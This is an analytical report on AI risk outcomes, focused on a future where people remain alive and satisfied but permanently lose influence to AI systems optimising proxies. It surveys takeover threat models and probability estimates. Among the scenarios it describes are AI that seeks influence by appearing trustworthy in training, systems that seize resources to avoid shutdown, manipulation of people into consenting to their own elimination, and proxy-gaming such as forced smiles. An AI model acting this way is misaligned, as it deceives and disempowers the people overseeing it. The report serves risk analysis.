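If people permanently lost their influence, they could not undo a mistake the way OpenAI undid its update to GPT-4o. The outcome would be irreversible, like extinction or permanent dictatorship, although it would look like neither to the people living through it. The table compares it with five other ways AI could ruin the future.

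| Outcome | Are people alive? | Are they satisfied? | Are the measures met? | Who steers? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Nobody is left to be | A few, such as zero complaints | AI systems or nobody | No |
| Takeover by AI with hidden aims | Perhaps many | Probably not for long | Only until the takeover | AI systems | No |
| Smiles produced by force | Yes, unless images replace them | They look it | Yes, if the measure is smiles | The AI system that produces the smiles | No |
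| Rule by a few people using AI | Mostly | The rulers are; others may not be | Those the rulers care about | The rulers | Perhaps, if they relent or lose their hold on the AI |
| Miserable dystopia | Yes | No | No, or only in false reports | A regime, AI systems or nobody | No, if it is locked in |
| AI meets its targets while people lose influence | Yes | Mostly | Yes | AI systems, or institutions that no longer respond to people | No |

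A good society would match the last row on life, satisfaction and measures. It would differ only in the last two columns, which statistics rarely cover.

The rows can overlap. A small group that controlled the AI could keep everyone else content, and most people would then have as little influence as in the last row. But the people in that group could still change course, which might matter a great deal if they were decent or open to persuasion.

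### Smiles produced by force

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed designing AI to love all humans. Developers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines. Human happiness would reinforce the new machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth, and use the predictions as further rewards.

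Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number. If nine people rate their happiness at 8 and a tenth rates it at 2, the average is 7.4, but it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, thought the plan would fail in another way. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) quotes him asking whether a network trained on smiling faces would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley. If it did, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The measure would then be higher than ever, but no people would be left.

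Hibbard considered this contradictory, because an AI able to control a galaxy could surely tell a drawing from a face. He also argued that anyone able to build such an AI could build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Yudkowsky answered that one can always appeal to a better algorithm without specifying it.

Intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem, because a system may be able to distinguish a drawing from a face and still get the same reward for both. A better recogniser would exclude the drawings, but it would not control how the smiles came about. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal "make us smile", which it achieves by paralysing people's facial muscles into a permanent grin. Even a perfect face recogniser would accept these smiles, because they are on the real faces of living people.

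People with paralysed faces might be terrified, whereas people in this outcome feel satisfied and say so. The difference is smaller if an AI changes people's feelings as well as their faces. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains, without their informed consent, so that they strongly approve of it. Persuasion, comfort and reassuring news might produce similar approval in a contented society, and it is hard to say when that becomes as bad as rewiring.

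If Hibbard's plan worked as he hoped, it might even lead to a society where people are content but have no influence. He expected the machines to be nearly infallible investors, solve social problems far better than social workers and relieve everyone of the need to work. People would understand the machines about as well as pets understand their owners, and would treat them as gods. He was more worried about a form of rule by a few people using AI, in which those who moved their minds into machines would have people who kept their human bodies at their mercy.

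### AI that seeks influence

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, AI systems pursue proxies such as low complaints or high profits. In the second half, they seek influence and meet their targets only because this is a good way to get it.

Christiano describes how training could accidentally produce systems that want influence. Developers test a huge number of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would score well, since high scores lead people to trust it with more. For example, a system that wanted to make paperclips in the distant future might do well in training because it reasoned that it would not get the chance otherwise.

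Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking would emerge. One reason to expect it often is that influence is useful for many different goals, while only a narrow range of goals matches what developers intended. On the other hand, developers change systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would emerge almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it.

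Testing could make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Catching a system that is only pretending requires knowing something it doesn't, and once AI systems can outthink people, people will need AI systems to do the testing.

Some of these systems would fail openly at first. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. People would respond, but if they dealt quickly with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as a warning.

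Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might set off a chain of failures, and influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders issuing an order and finding that it has no effect.

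Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He pointed out that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that many military commanders became warlords at about the same time in early twentieth-century China, without much coordination. Ngo later lowered his confidence in Christiano's scenario because it was too vague about what the systems would control and how well they would need to cooperate.

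Another reader pointed out that each system would be tempted to act too early in order to beat its rivals, which would make people more likely to notice and respond.

In the contented society, the AI systems really pursue high satisfaction, so after people lose the power to stop them, they still have a use for satisfied people, or at least for something that their measure counts as satisfied people. But systems that reported high satisfaction only to gain trust no longer need to report it once people can't stop them.

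Readers have often confused the two scenarios. A Vox article described the 2019 post as a story of human irrelevance, and Christiano accepted that he had not made the end state clear. According to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, journalists concluded from the post's original wording that a sudden or violent takeover was relatively unlikely.

### Classes of existential catastrophe

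In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. He defines all four in relation to technological maturity, roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that a civilisation could achieve.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it.
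- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches it in a way that is terribly and permanently flawed.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

The contented society fits best under flawed realisation, if its AI systems continue to develop new technology. But Bostrom's four classes depend on how far technology gets and how good the result is, and depend little on who is in control. If the systems stopped all innovation because residents complained less when nothing changed, the same society would count as permanently stagnant. If the systems ran everything so well that the result was not seriously flawed, the society would belong to none of the four classes.

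In Ord's scheme, a society whose people are content but have lost influence over outcomes would be an inescapable dystopia. He divides these dystopias by who wants them. In some, nobody wants the situation but people can't coordinate to change it. In others, a small group forces it on everyone else. In the third kind, most people want it but are mistaken.

Ord's division of dystopias has no obvious place for people who like everything they can see about their situation. Their contentment suggests a dystopia that people want, but they want safe streets and pleasant homes, and may never have thought about whether to give up their influence. If competition between companies and states led them there, the cause looks more like that of a dystopia nobody wants, but the inhabitants of such a dystopia would presumably be unhappy.

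Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI defines the catastrophe as the permanent, involuntary disempowerment of humanity. This definition fits more closely because it concerns control directly and doesn't require anyone to die or suffer. But "involuntary" is ambiguous. Suppose a city gladly signs twenty contracts with AI companies and finds that the contracts together leave the council powerless. The loss was voluntary if "involuntary" means against people's wishes at the time, but involuntary if it means without informed consent, since nobody agreed to the contracts' combined effect.

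The second reading is more useful here, but it leaves out one case. A population might understand exactly what it was giving up and vote to hand over control permanently. Its descendants could then meet all four conditions of the outcome studied here, even though the original decision was voluntary. It is unclear whether the descendants' own loss would count as voluntary, since they had no say in the decision.

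The classification also depends on what kind of life people are left with. Clarke lists four ways that the first half of Christiano's post might end:

- People slowly die out, as insects do in a world that humans dominate.
- Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
- Life is better than today and people keep some influence, but their values are only one of many forces.
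- Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way and AI systems now pursue much of what they value.

The virtual realities come closest to the contented society, if their inhabitants say they are satisfied. Clarke thinks Christiano had the third ending in mind, but doesn't see why it should be the most likely. People lose only part of their influence in that ending, so it is milder than the outcome studied here.

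### Would the state last?

Shulman thought partial failures were unstable, but he could imagine one lasting mixture of human and AI control, in which AI systems seized some countries before others had solved alignment. The United States and China might fall to their own AI systems while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remained under human control. That balance of power between states doesn't explain why people in the conquered countries would stay alive, let alone content.

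Christiano accepted that a robot takeover might follow within about a year of the loss of control. He expected dangerous AI to arrive only just before an explosion of technological progress, when a year might bring as much change as decades do now. If people build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that collects its energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He admitted that the first half of his post was misleading about this, and said he had concentrated on the earlier period because he thought it contained the last chance to avoid disaster.

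If he is right, a society that lost control in 2048 and was destroyed in 2049 would have met all four conditions for a year. The outcome in the last row of the table would then be a stage on the way to an outcome in one of the first two rows.

An AI takeover might not alarm anyone. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the 2019 post, could easily imagine AI gaining control mostly through persuasion and manipulation, and getting rid of people later as an afterthought. Everyone might agree to "voluntary" euthanasia without understanding what it meant, and stay satisfied until they died.

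Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, argued that an AI pursuing almost any simple measure far enough would destroy people. A law enforcement system might start with education programmes and less lead pollution, but it would have no clear point at which to stop before rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly obedient. A system that fights cancer could eliminate the disease by killing everyone who might get it. Hobson thought living humans were such a specific arrangement of matter that they would survive only if some AI aimed to preserve them. He thought several powerful systems with different measures would be no safer, because they might destroy people while fighting each other or cooperate to build something equally inhuman. He allowed that people might survive for decades first.

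What happens to people depends heavily on the exact measure. A system that maximises the *percentage* of satisfied residents can reach 100 with a single resident, while one that maximises the *number* of satisfied residents scores higher by keeping many alive. Some measures also have a limit. Once complaints reach zero, rewiring people can't reduce them further. But any living resident might complain later, so a system that minimises future complaints could still improve its score by making sure that nobody ever does.

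Hobson's argument is strongest for systems that can do almost anything and never stop looking for a higher score. He makes an exception for "intrinsically conservative" goals, which favour keeping the world roughly as it is. A system might also lack the ability or inclination to pursue a higher score to such extremes. His argument therefore shows why a contented society would be fragile, but it doesn't prove that it must end.

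### The best case for survival without control

Powerful AI systems might keep people alive because doing so would take almost none of their resources. Redwood Research considers a case in which misaligned AI takes over and begins a huge industrial expansion into space. Without some reason to protect people, the systems would probably kill them as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. Protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

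Even a slight concern for people could therefore be enough for an AI to keep them alive. Suppose an AI values human survival only a millionth as much as everything else it could do with its resources. If keeping humans alive uses a billionth of those resources, the AI still gains a thousand times as much value as it gives up. The concern might be left over from training. It might also come from bargaining, if the AI expected to meet aliens who cared about humans and would offer something in return for human survival. Redwood Research also considers more speculative bargains with beings the AI could never meet.

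Redwood Research puts the chance that AI would have at least this slight motivation at about 85 per cent, but the motivation might not be enough. An impatient AI could be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be racing for resources, so that any system that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might never act on such a low priority. Allowing for these possibilities, Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that a slight motivation would exist and be sufficient.

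A reader of the notes was much more pessimistic and put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If training had left some trace of human values in an AI that took over, the reader expected that people would still not survive and that the AI would produce crude simulated humans who said "amazing work" all day.

Wei Dai suggested that people might also survive because influence-seeking AI expected to gain most of the universe anyway, and so saw no reason to risk trouble by taking what little people had left. People could then keep their homes, money and elections indefinitely. Wei Dai thought this would still be almost as bad as a violent takeover, because people would lose nearly all of the future.

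It is also easier to explain why people would survive than why they would be content. An AI with only a slight concern for people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the biosphere, and Redwood Research notes that preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants. For people to stay content, the systems would also have to keep seeking their approval. In the most favourable case, therefore, the measure counts real, living people, and the systems are patient, do not compete too hard and have no easier way to get the same score. Nothing rules this out, but all these conditions would have to hold for a very long time.

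Humanity's effect on other species offers a rough comparison. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimates the share of species that die out when a much more capable one appears, using cases such as the large animals that disappeared after humans arrived. The estimates range from 0 to 67 per cent, with a weighted average of 6.69 per cent. He rightly treats the share of resources that the newcomer captures as a separate question. Most wild species still exist, but none has any say in what humans do to its habitat. Humans never tried to win the approval of wild animals, however, so the comparison is better evidence that people could survive without control than that they would be content.

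An article in Scientific American starts from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. If this is true, extinction is less likely, but those traits wouldn't protect people from losing influence, since an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to run the economy and the state.

### How likely is it?

Nobody has published a probability for exactly this outcome, and most estimates combine it with others. In an August 2020 survey, 135 researchers in AI safety and governance were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied. The five named scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, the two scenarios in *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

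The median answers for the named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. But respondents disagreed a great deal. Almost two-thirds of them gave at least three of the scenarios 10 per cent or less, while every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

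The survey's organisers described the first half of Christiano's post as AI pursuing easily measured goals and "causing us to permanently lose some influence over the future". They excluded cases that turned into a takeover by influence-seeking AI or a superintelligence. Their description covers a partial loss of influence, and the question did not mention whether people were satisfied. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it shows what specialists thought before most of the systems discussed in this report existed. The median respondent gave a combined probability of 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

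Christiano published his own estimates in 2023 and separated outcomes that people often confuse. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. This was made up of 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 per cent for takeover by the later systems that those systems build. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. And he gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in the same ten years. The figures fit together as follows:

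| How the future is spoiled | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| Other causes during rapid change | 9% | 15% |

Outcomes in which most people are still alive after ten years account for 26 of the 46 percentage points. The contented society could be one of these, either as a world that AI governs without killing most people or as one of Christiano's other examples, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. The 26 per cent also covers miserable worlds and those in which most people die later, so it isn't an estimate of how likely people are to end up contented but without influence.

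Christiano warned that his figures were rough guesses and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next. He generally thought the world was fairly robust against extinction but less so against takeover and other failures, because no outside feedback keeps those in check.

In autumn 2025, Redwood Research guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and had about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. The extinction risk comes mainly from a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, with smaller contributions from the takeover itself and from AI that actively wants people dead. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people would die on average, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to expected deaths.

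If these figures are right, many people would survive under AI rule, but the figures don't apply well to a gradual loss of influence. Redwood Research's definition of takeover excludes cases where AI gains power by trading with people and largely keeping its side of the deals, and cases where some other group of humans controls the AI. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe would fall outside the definition for one of these reasons.

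Replying to Redwood Research in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that superintelligence would probably lead to either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. He gives a 29 per cent chance that it wipes people out or leaves a tiny number in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. These estimates are consistent only if very few takeovers leave nearly everyone alive.

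But Levin's argument depends on people resisting, and contented people who hadn't noticed their loss of influence would have no reason to resist. They might survive longer than he expects because they posed no threat, or be easier to kill later because they had no defence.

Some recent estimates combine extinction and disempowerment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* disagrees and gives a 2.6 per cent chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". It gives about an 8 per cent chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Neither figure shows how many of those futures would still have people in them, or whether those people would object to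 their situation.

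## What the future could lose, and whether it could still be good

A society whose people are alive and satisfied but powerless could be a disaster even if nobody in it suffers. Its future might hold much less value than it could have, and its people could no longer correct their mistakes, including mistakes about what is valuable.

### The argument from lost potential

The first argument has four premises and a conclusion:

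1. The future could hold far more value than the present.
2. How much value it holds depends on who or what steers it.
3. AI systems that pursue measurable proxies would steer it badly.
4. People who have permanently lost their influence can't change course.
5. So a society that loses its influence in this way loses most of the value its future could have held.

Only the first premise needs a view about the far future. About 8 billion people are alive today. If the population stayed at that size and everyone lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion over the next million years. On these assumptions, nearly everyone whose life could go well or badly has yet to be born.

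People can reject this premise without disputing the arithmetic. For someone who thinks a benefit counts for 1 per cent less with each year of delay, an endless future of years as good as this one would be worth only about 100 times as much as this year. Some philosophers also deny that adding happy people makes the world better, so they would not count the absence of future people as a loss.

The other premises apply on any timescale. A person who cares only about their grandchildren can believe that AI systems will steer society badly and that nobody will be able to stop them. That person should expect a loss, but a much smaller one than someone thinking about the next million years would expect.

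The second premise would be false if competition or accident determined the outcome whoever was in charge, because losing influence would then make little difference. The third premise depends on what is valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, fully optimising a proxy drives down whatever the proxy leaves out. But suppose AI systems settled other planets to increase the number of people who report being satisfied. If the reports were true and happiness were all that mattered, the result might be close to the best possible future. Someone who also valued knowledge or freedom might think a great deal had been lost.

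The loss also depends on how different values combine. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses the idea that a future's value is the product of several factors. If there are ten factors and a society achieves 80 per cent of what is possible on each, it gets only about 11 per cent of the possible value. If it scores zero on one factor, it gets nothing. If value were the average of the ten, a zero on one factor would remove only a tenth of the possible value. A proxy that omits one important thing is therefore far more dangerous if values multiply than if they add up.

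### Christiano's estimate of the loss

Christiano told Filan that he often thinks about catastrophes by the expected fraction of humanity's potential they destroy, without a sharp line between giant and moderate losses. His 2021 guess that failure to align AI would reduce this potential by 10 to 20 per cent is an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which people succeed.

An expected loss of 15 per cent of humanity's potential is compatible with quite different chances of failure. The chance would be about 16 per cent if every failure destroyed 95 per cent of that potential, and 30 per cent if a typical failure destroyed half of it.

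Christiano called this one of the worst problems, although he thought it accounted for a minority of the ways humanity will fall short of its potential. He added that humanity can't take many 20 per cent losses before it has no potential left. Three such losses in a row would leave 51 per cent, and ten would leave 11 per cent.

He thought even a complete failure would probably leave something better than a barren Earth. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes, and then questions, a harsher version of the usual worry, in which superhuman systems with their own goals would probably want outcomes about as bad as an empty universe. Christiano's typical bad case is a compromise between AI systems that want paperclips and people who want to flourish. If the systems are much more competent than people, people may get very little, and the future may be "basically all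 paperclips".

People in the contented society would keep their comfortable lives. A planet of comfortable people is worth far more than a dead planet, but it might be worth very little compared with what people could have done with a galaxy's resources. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against treating a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best one. Even today's world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction. "Losing nearly all potential" therefore describes how a future compares with the best alternative, not what it would be like to live there.

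### Would people have done much better?

A fairer baseline for judging a society whose people have lost influence is the future they would probably have made if they had kept it. That future might also fall far short of the best possible one, which is often the baseline in the argument from lost potential.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be on average if people avoid such a loss, as a share of the best they could feasibly achieve. He thinks the probability of surviving is above 80 per cent, but that flourishing is below 10 per cent.

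Suppose the figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best, a gain of 2 per cent. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80 per cent of cases where people survive, a gain of 72 per cent. MacAskill also gives more extreme examples:

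| Chance of surviving | Value if people survive | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making survivors flourish fully | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

These figures compare the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that flourishing is difficult to improve, and he doesn't claim that flourishing should take priority over survival.

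His figures make losing influence look less harmful in one respect. If people who kept their influence would achieve only 10 per cent of the best feasible value, losing it could reduce the value achieved by at most 10 percentage points on average. If a future run on proxies achieved 1 per cent, the loss would be 9 points, compared with 99 if people would otherwise have achieved all of the best feasible value. If it achieved 10 per cent, people would have lost their influence but, on average, no value.

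But people who keep their influence can also do better than expected. If researchers found a way to make the future twice as good, a society still able to change course could use the discovery. The contented society could use it only if the change also raised the scores its systems were pursuing.

How much this matters depends on how hard it is to reach a very good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value. Such a future would be likely if many kinds of society qualified, since people could then reach one without aiming for it. It would also be likely if only a few kinds qualified but most people came to recognise them, or if those who did could compromise with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any of these conditions holds. If many kinds of society did qualify, systems pursuing proxies might produce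 one by accident, and the third premise of the argument from lost potential would be weak. If only a few qualify, somebody has to look for them and be able to act on what they find.

People might also mistake the contented society for success. MacAskill says that someone asked to imagine utopia might describe today's society without its most obvious flaws and with plenty of what people now want. A society with no crime, disease or poverty would fit that description. He thinks the present world might be far closer to such a utopia than that utopia is to the best feasible futures. Statistics that compare a society with its own past could show enormous progress even if the society had missed most of what it could have achieved.

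### Mistakes that nobody could correct

The argument from error correction starts from the claim that people's present values are probably mistaken in places. Societies have corrected some of their past mistakes because people could object, persuade others and change the rules. If a society can't change course, its remaining mistakes become permanent. This argument doesn't depend on assuming that there will be trillions of future people.

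Suppose that in 1800 AI systems had learned what British voters approved of and had kept society pleasing to such voters forever. Those voters were all men, and most would have seen nothing wrong with women being unable to vote. The systems could have met their targets every year without ever giving women the vote.

People in 2026 are probably still making moral mistakes. In 2015 the philosopher Evan Williams explored the possibility that present-day society is committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. If a society has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of ten important moral questions, and the answers are independent, its chance of being right about all ten is about 35 per cent.

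This argument does not require moral truths that exist independently of what anyone thinks. MacAskill suggests that people who don't believe in such truths can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. On this reading, a society is mistaken if its values differ from those its members would reach by thinking carefully with better information.

Being able to change course is not always an advantage, because people can also replace a good value with a bad one. Suppose that in each generation, a society corrects a fraction f of its mistaken views and abandons a fraction b of its correct ones. In the long run, the share of its views that are correct approaches

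f / (f + b).

If a society corrects 30 per cent of its moral mistakes and abandons 2 per cent of its correct views in each period, the share of moral questions it gets right settles at about 94 per cent. If it abandons 10 per cent of its correct views instead, the share settles at 75 per cent, and a society that was already right about 90 per cent of moral questions would have done better to freeze its values. For change to improve on 90 per cent, the percentage of mistakes corrected must be more than nine times the percentage of correct views abandoned.

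The argument from error correction therefore holds only if people think well as well as freely. Christiano told Filan that humanity is ideally in the process of working out what it wants, how people should live together and what to do with the universe. His other worry is that AI could change how people discuss these questions and take over much of the thinking. He would be scared if he learned that the worlds with and without AI would end up with very different views about what is good, although he wouldn't know which views were right.

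He thinks humanity won't get many attempts at this, because a society that took a bad path would end up content with it. Its satisfaction wouldn't be evidence that it had chosen well. This could happen even if AI obeyed every order, as long as it also changed which orders people wanted to give.

Permanent mistakes may be more likely in future than in the past. MacAskill argues that early choices might last because people or institutions may gain more control over the future, and because there may be fewer disruptions. In the past, rulers died and rivals overthrew weakened regimes. An AI system could copy its goals exactly into its replacement, and a worldwide government would have no foreign rivals. These conditions could produce lock-in even if nobody wanted a permanent outcome.

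Some people might welcome lock-in if it protected something good, such as a ban on slavery, which could lapse if it were only temporary. The same methods could also make a mistaken law permanent, and the people who passed it would be just as sure that they were right. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments. A society could make a rule hard to break for 50 years and then require a fresh decision.

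### Could AI successors make good use of the future?

AI systems might correct moral mistakes that people never noticed. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a society run by AI could achieve a near-best future if its systems came to hold the right moral view and acted on it. A good outcome would then not require human control. MacAskill leaves open, however, whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process.

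In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano asked which AIs would be "good successors", meaning that people should be happy for them to take over even though they were not trying to help people. He distinguished whether an AI can suffer, and so deserves moral concern, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. If a chess program suffered whenever it lost, its suffering would be a reason to treat it kindly, but not a reason to let it fill the universe with chessboards.

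Christiano thought many people see AI as humanity's children and expect to be happy with whatever it chooses to do. He found it equally realistic to compare AI to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise profit or some distorted version of profit. He considered neither comparison accurate. But the corporation is the closer match for systems that developers select by complaint counts or sales. Selecting them this way doesn't test whether the universe would be better if the systems got more of what they pursued.

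*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often undervalue these futures because they picture a machine that makes paperclips. An AI that learned from human writing might care about more than that, and it might be conscious, perhaps more so than people are. Defenders of AI successors can add that most people don't devote their lives to making the universe as good as possible either, so AI should be compared with real people rather than perfectly wise ones. Their view of people fits MacAskill's low estimate of what a surviving humanity would achieve.

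These points show that a future run by AI could still have value, but they are much weaker evidence that systems pursuing a proxy would create valuable lives. Replying to a reader of his essay, Christiano said that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experiences. If an AI wanted some kind of object and those objects turned out to be conscious, he expected little value to result, because no one would be trying to make their lives good. A system that didn't care about suffering might create billions of suffering workers if they were cheaper than the alternative.

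He used a thought experiment to illustrate how people might choose a successor. People would simulate the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They would then test whether the simulated civilisation, in the same position, would give control to another simulated civilisation if the alternative was a risk of extinction. If it would, people would tell its members about the real world and let them take over. Because the simulated people would run on computers, they could think much faster than humans and would be less vulnerable to ecological disaster.

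The test relies on the golden rule of treating others as you would want them to treat you. Humans would want mercy if they were in the simulation, and they would have more reason to offer it to a civilisation that would do the same. But a civilisation that knew about the test could pass it by pretending. Another reader objected that predicting how aliens would behave after gaining control might be about as hard as aligning AI. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* also points out that the simulated people might really suffer, and that the experiment would create whole civilisations of them.

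Christiano concluded that people should prefer aligned AI even if they knew how to build a successor that was probably good. Handing over control would be irreversible, and aligned AI would let people take their time and do it later if they decided that was best. He saw a good successor as a possible fallback if aligning AI proved too difficult.

Some people would reject the plan no matter how good the successor was. Moorhouse distinguishes "humanity forever" views from views that are more open to changing values. Someone who cares about the survival of today's communities and traditions would count their replacement by happier and wiser beings as a loss, while someone who cares only about the amount of happiness or wisdom would not. These two people could agree about everything the AI would do and still disagree about whether to let it take over.

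### Handing over control on purpose

People might also transfer control to AI knowingly and peacefully. Four things could distinguish such a decision from the failure: people's consent, their understanding, the AI's values, and a way to take control back. The four don't always go together:

| How control passes | Did people consent? | Did they understand? | Does the AI have good values? | Can they take control back? |
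|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city hires AI for five years and keeps staff who could replace it | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Yes |
| A city signs many useful contracts that together leave it powerless | Only to each contract | No | No | No |
| Voters permanently appoint a successor that they have studied for generations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI seizes power and turns out to rule well | No | No | Yes | No |

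Whether people have permanently lost their influence depends on whether they can still replace the system. The city with a five-year contract may have chosen a poor system, but it can still find that out and replace it. The other cases permanently remove people's influence, though two of them might turn out well. Consent, understanding and good values affect whether that is a wrong or a loss, but they don't restore anybody's influence.

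Later generations can't consent to a permanent decision, and today's public would not have consented either if a company decided for everyone. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano what would make him ready to "hand off the baton" to AI. Christiano, who was then on a trust that would choose most of Anthropic's board, said that neither he nor Anthropic should make that decision. He expected the answer would almost always be that humanity was not ready, since most people were not even taking part in the discussion.

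People may also agree to things they can't understand. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator and justifies the design with physics that nobody can follow. If people refuse, they permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. If they agree, they can only wait and see whether the results are good. Waiting works if they can dismantle the design, but after a permanent transfer of control they could no longer act on what they saw.

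If an AI had exactly the right values, people might not need to understand its plans. In 2004, Yudkowsky tried to specify those values. He called them coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. An AI that followed this volition might refuse a request people made today because they would reject the request after more thought.

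If people in a society governed this way voted for something foolish, nothing would happen, so they would lack real influence as measured by what changes when people choose differently. But if their deeper values had been different, the AI would have acted differently, so those values would still shape the future. Whether this was a good outcome would depend on how accurately the AI had worked out those values, and people could not correct it if it had made a mistake.

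In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, defines a strong utopia as an outcome that achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value. He thinks people would certainly get one if they gave superintelligent AI their ideal goals. One reader described coherent extrapolated volition as a good way of "hand-waving" at what is valuable. That description is fair, because naming the right goal doesn't show how to find it or check that an AI has it.

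In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai feared that people would choose badly even with AI systems helping them. He imagined groups colonising the universe, each building its own version of utopia. Some of these utopias might be terrible, and others might waste the chance to build something much better. These people would have consented and kept their influence, at least at first. Christiano agreed that this could happen but considered it separate from the problem of intent alignment, which might produce AI systems that could help with it.

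In response to this danger, MacAskill warns against any fixed vision of an ideal future. He assumes that people have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He prefers to aim for viatopia, his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Such a society would plausibly have very little existential risk, make room for many moral views, make major decisions carefully and keep many possible futures open. The contented society might also have low existential risk, but it would have closed off the other futures.

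Christiano similarly told Patel that people should separate fast technological change from the much slower decision about whether they want successors. Building powerful AI might take years, but he thought people would naturally want several generations to decide what kind of beings should come after them. He would probably be unhappy to see machines replace humans even in 100 years. Until people decide, AI could run companies and even fight wars on their behalf. He thought people should not build AI if doing so required being ready to hand the world over to it.

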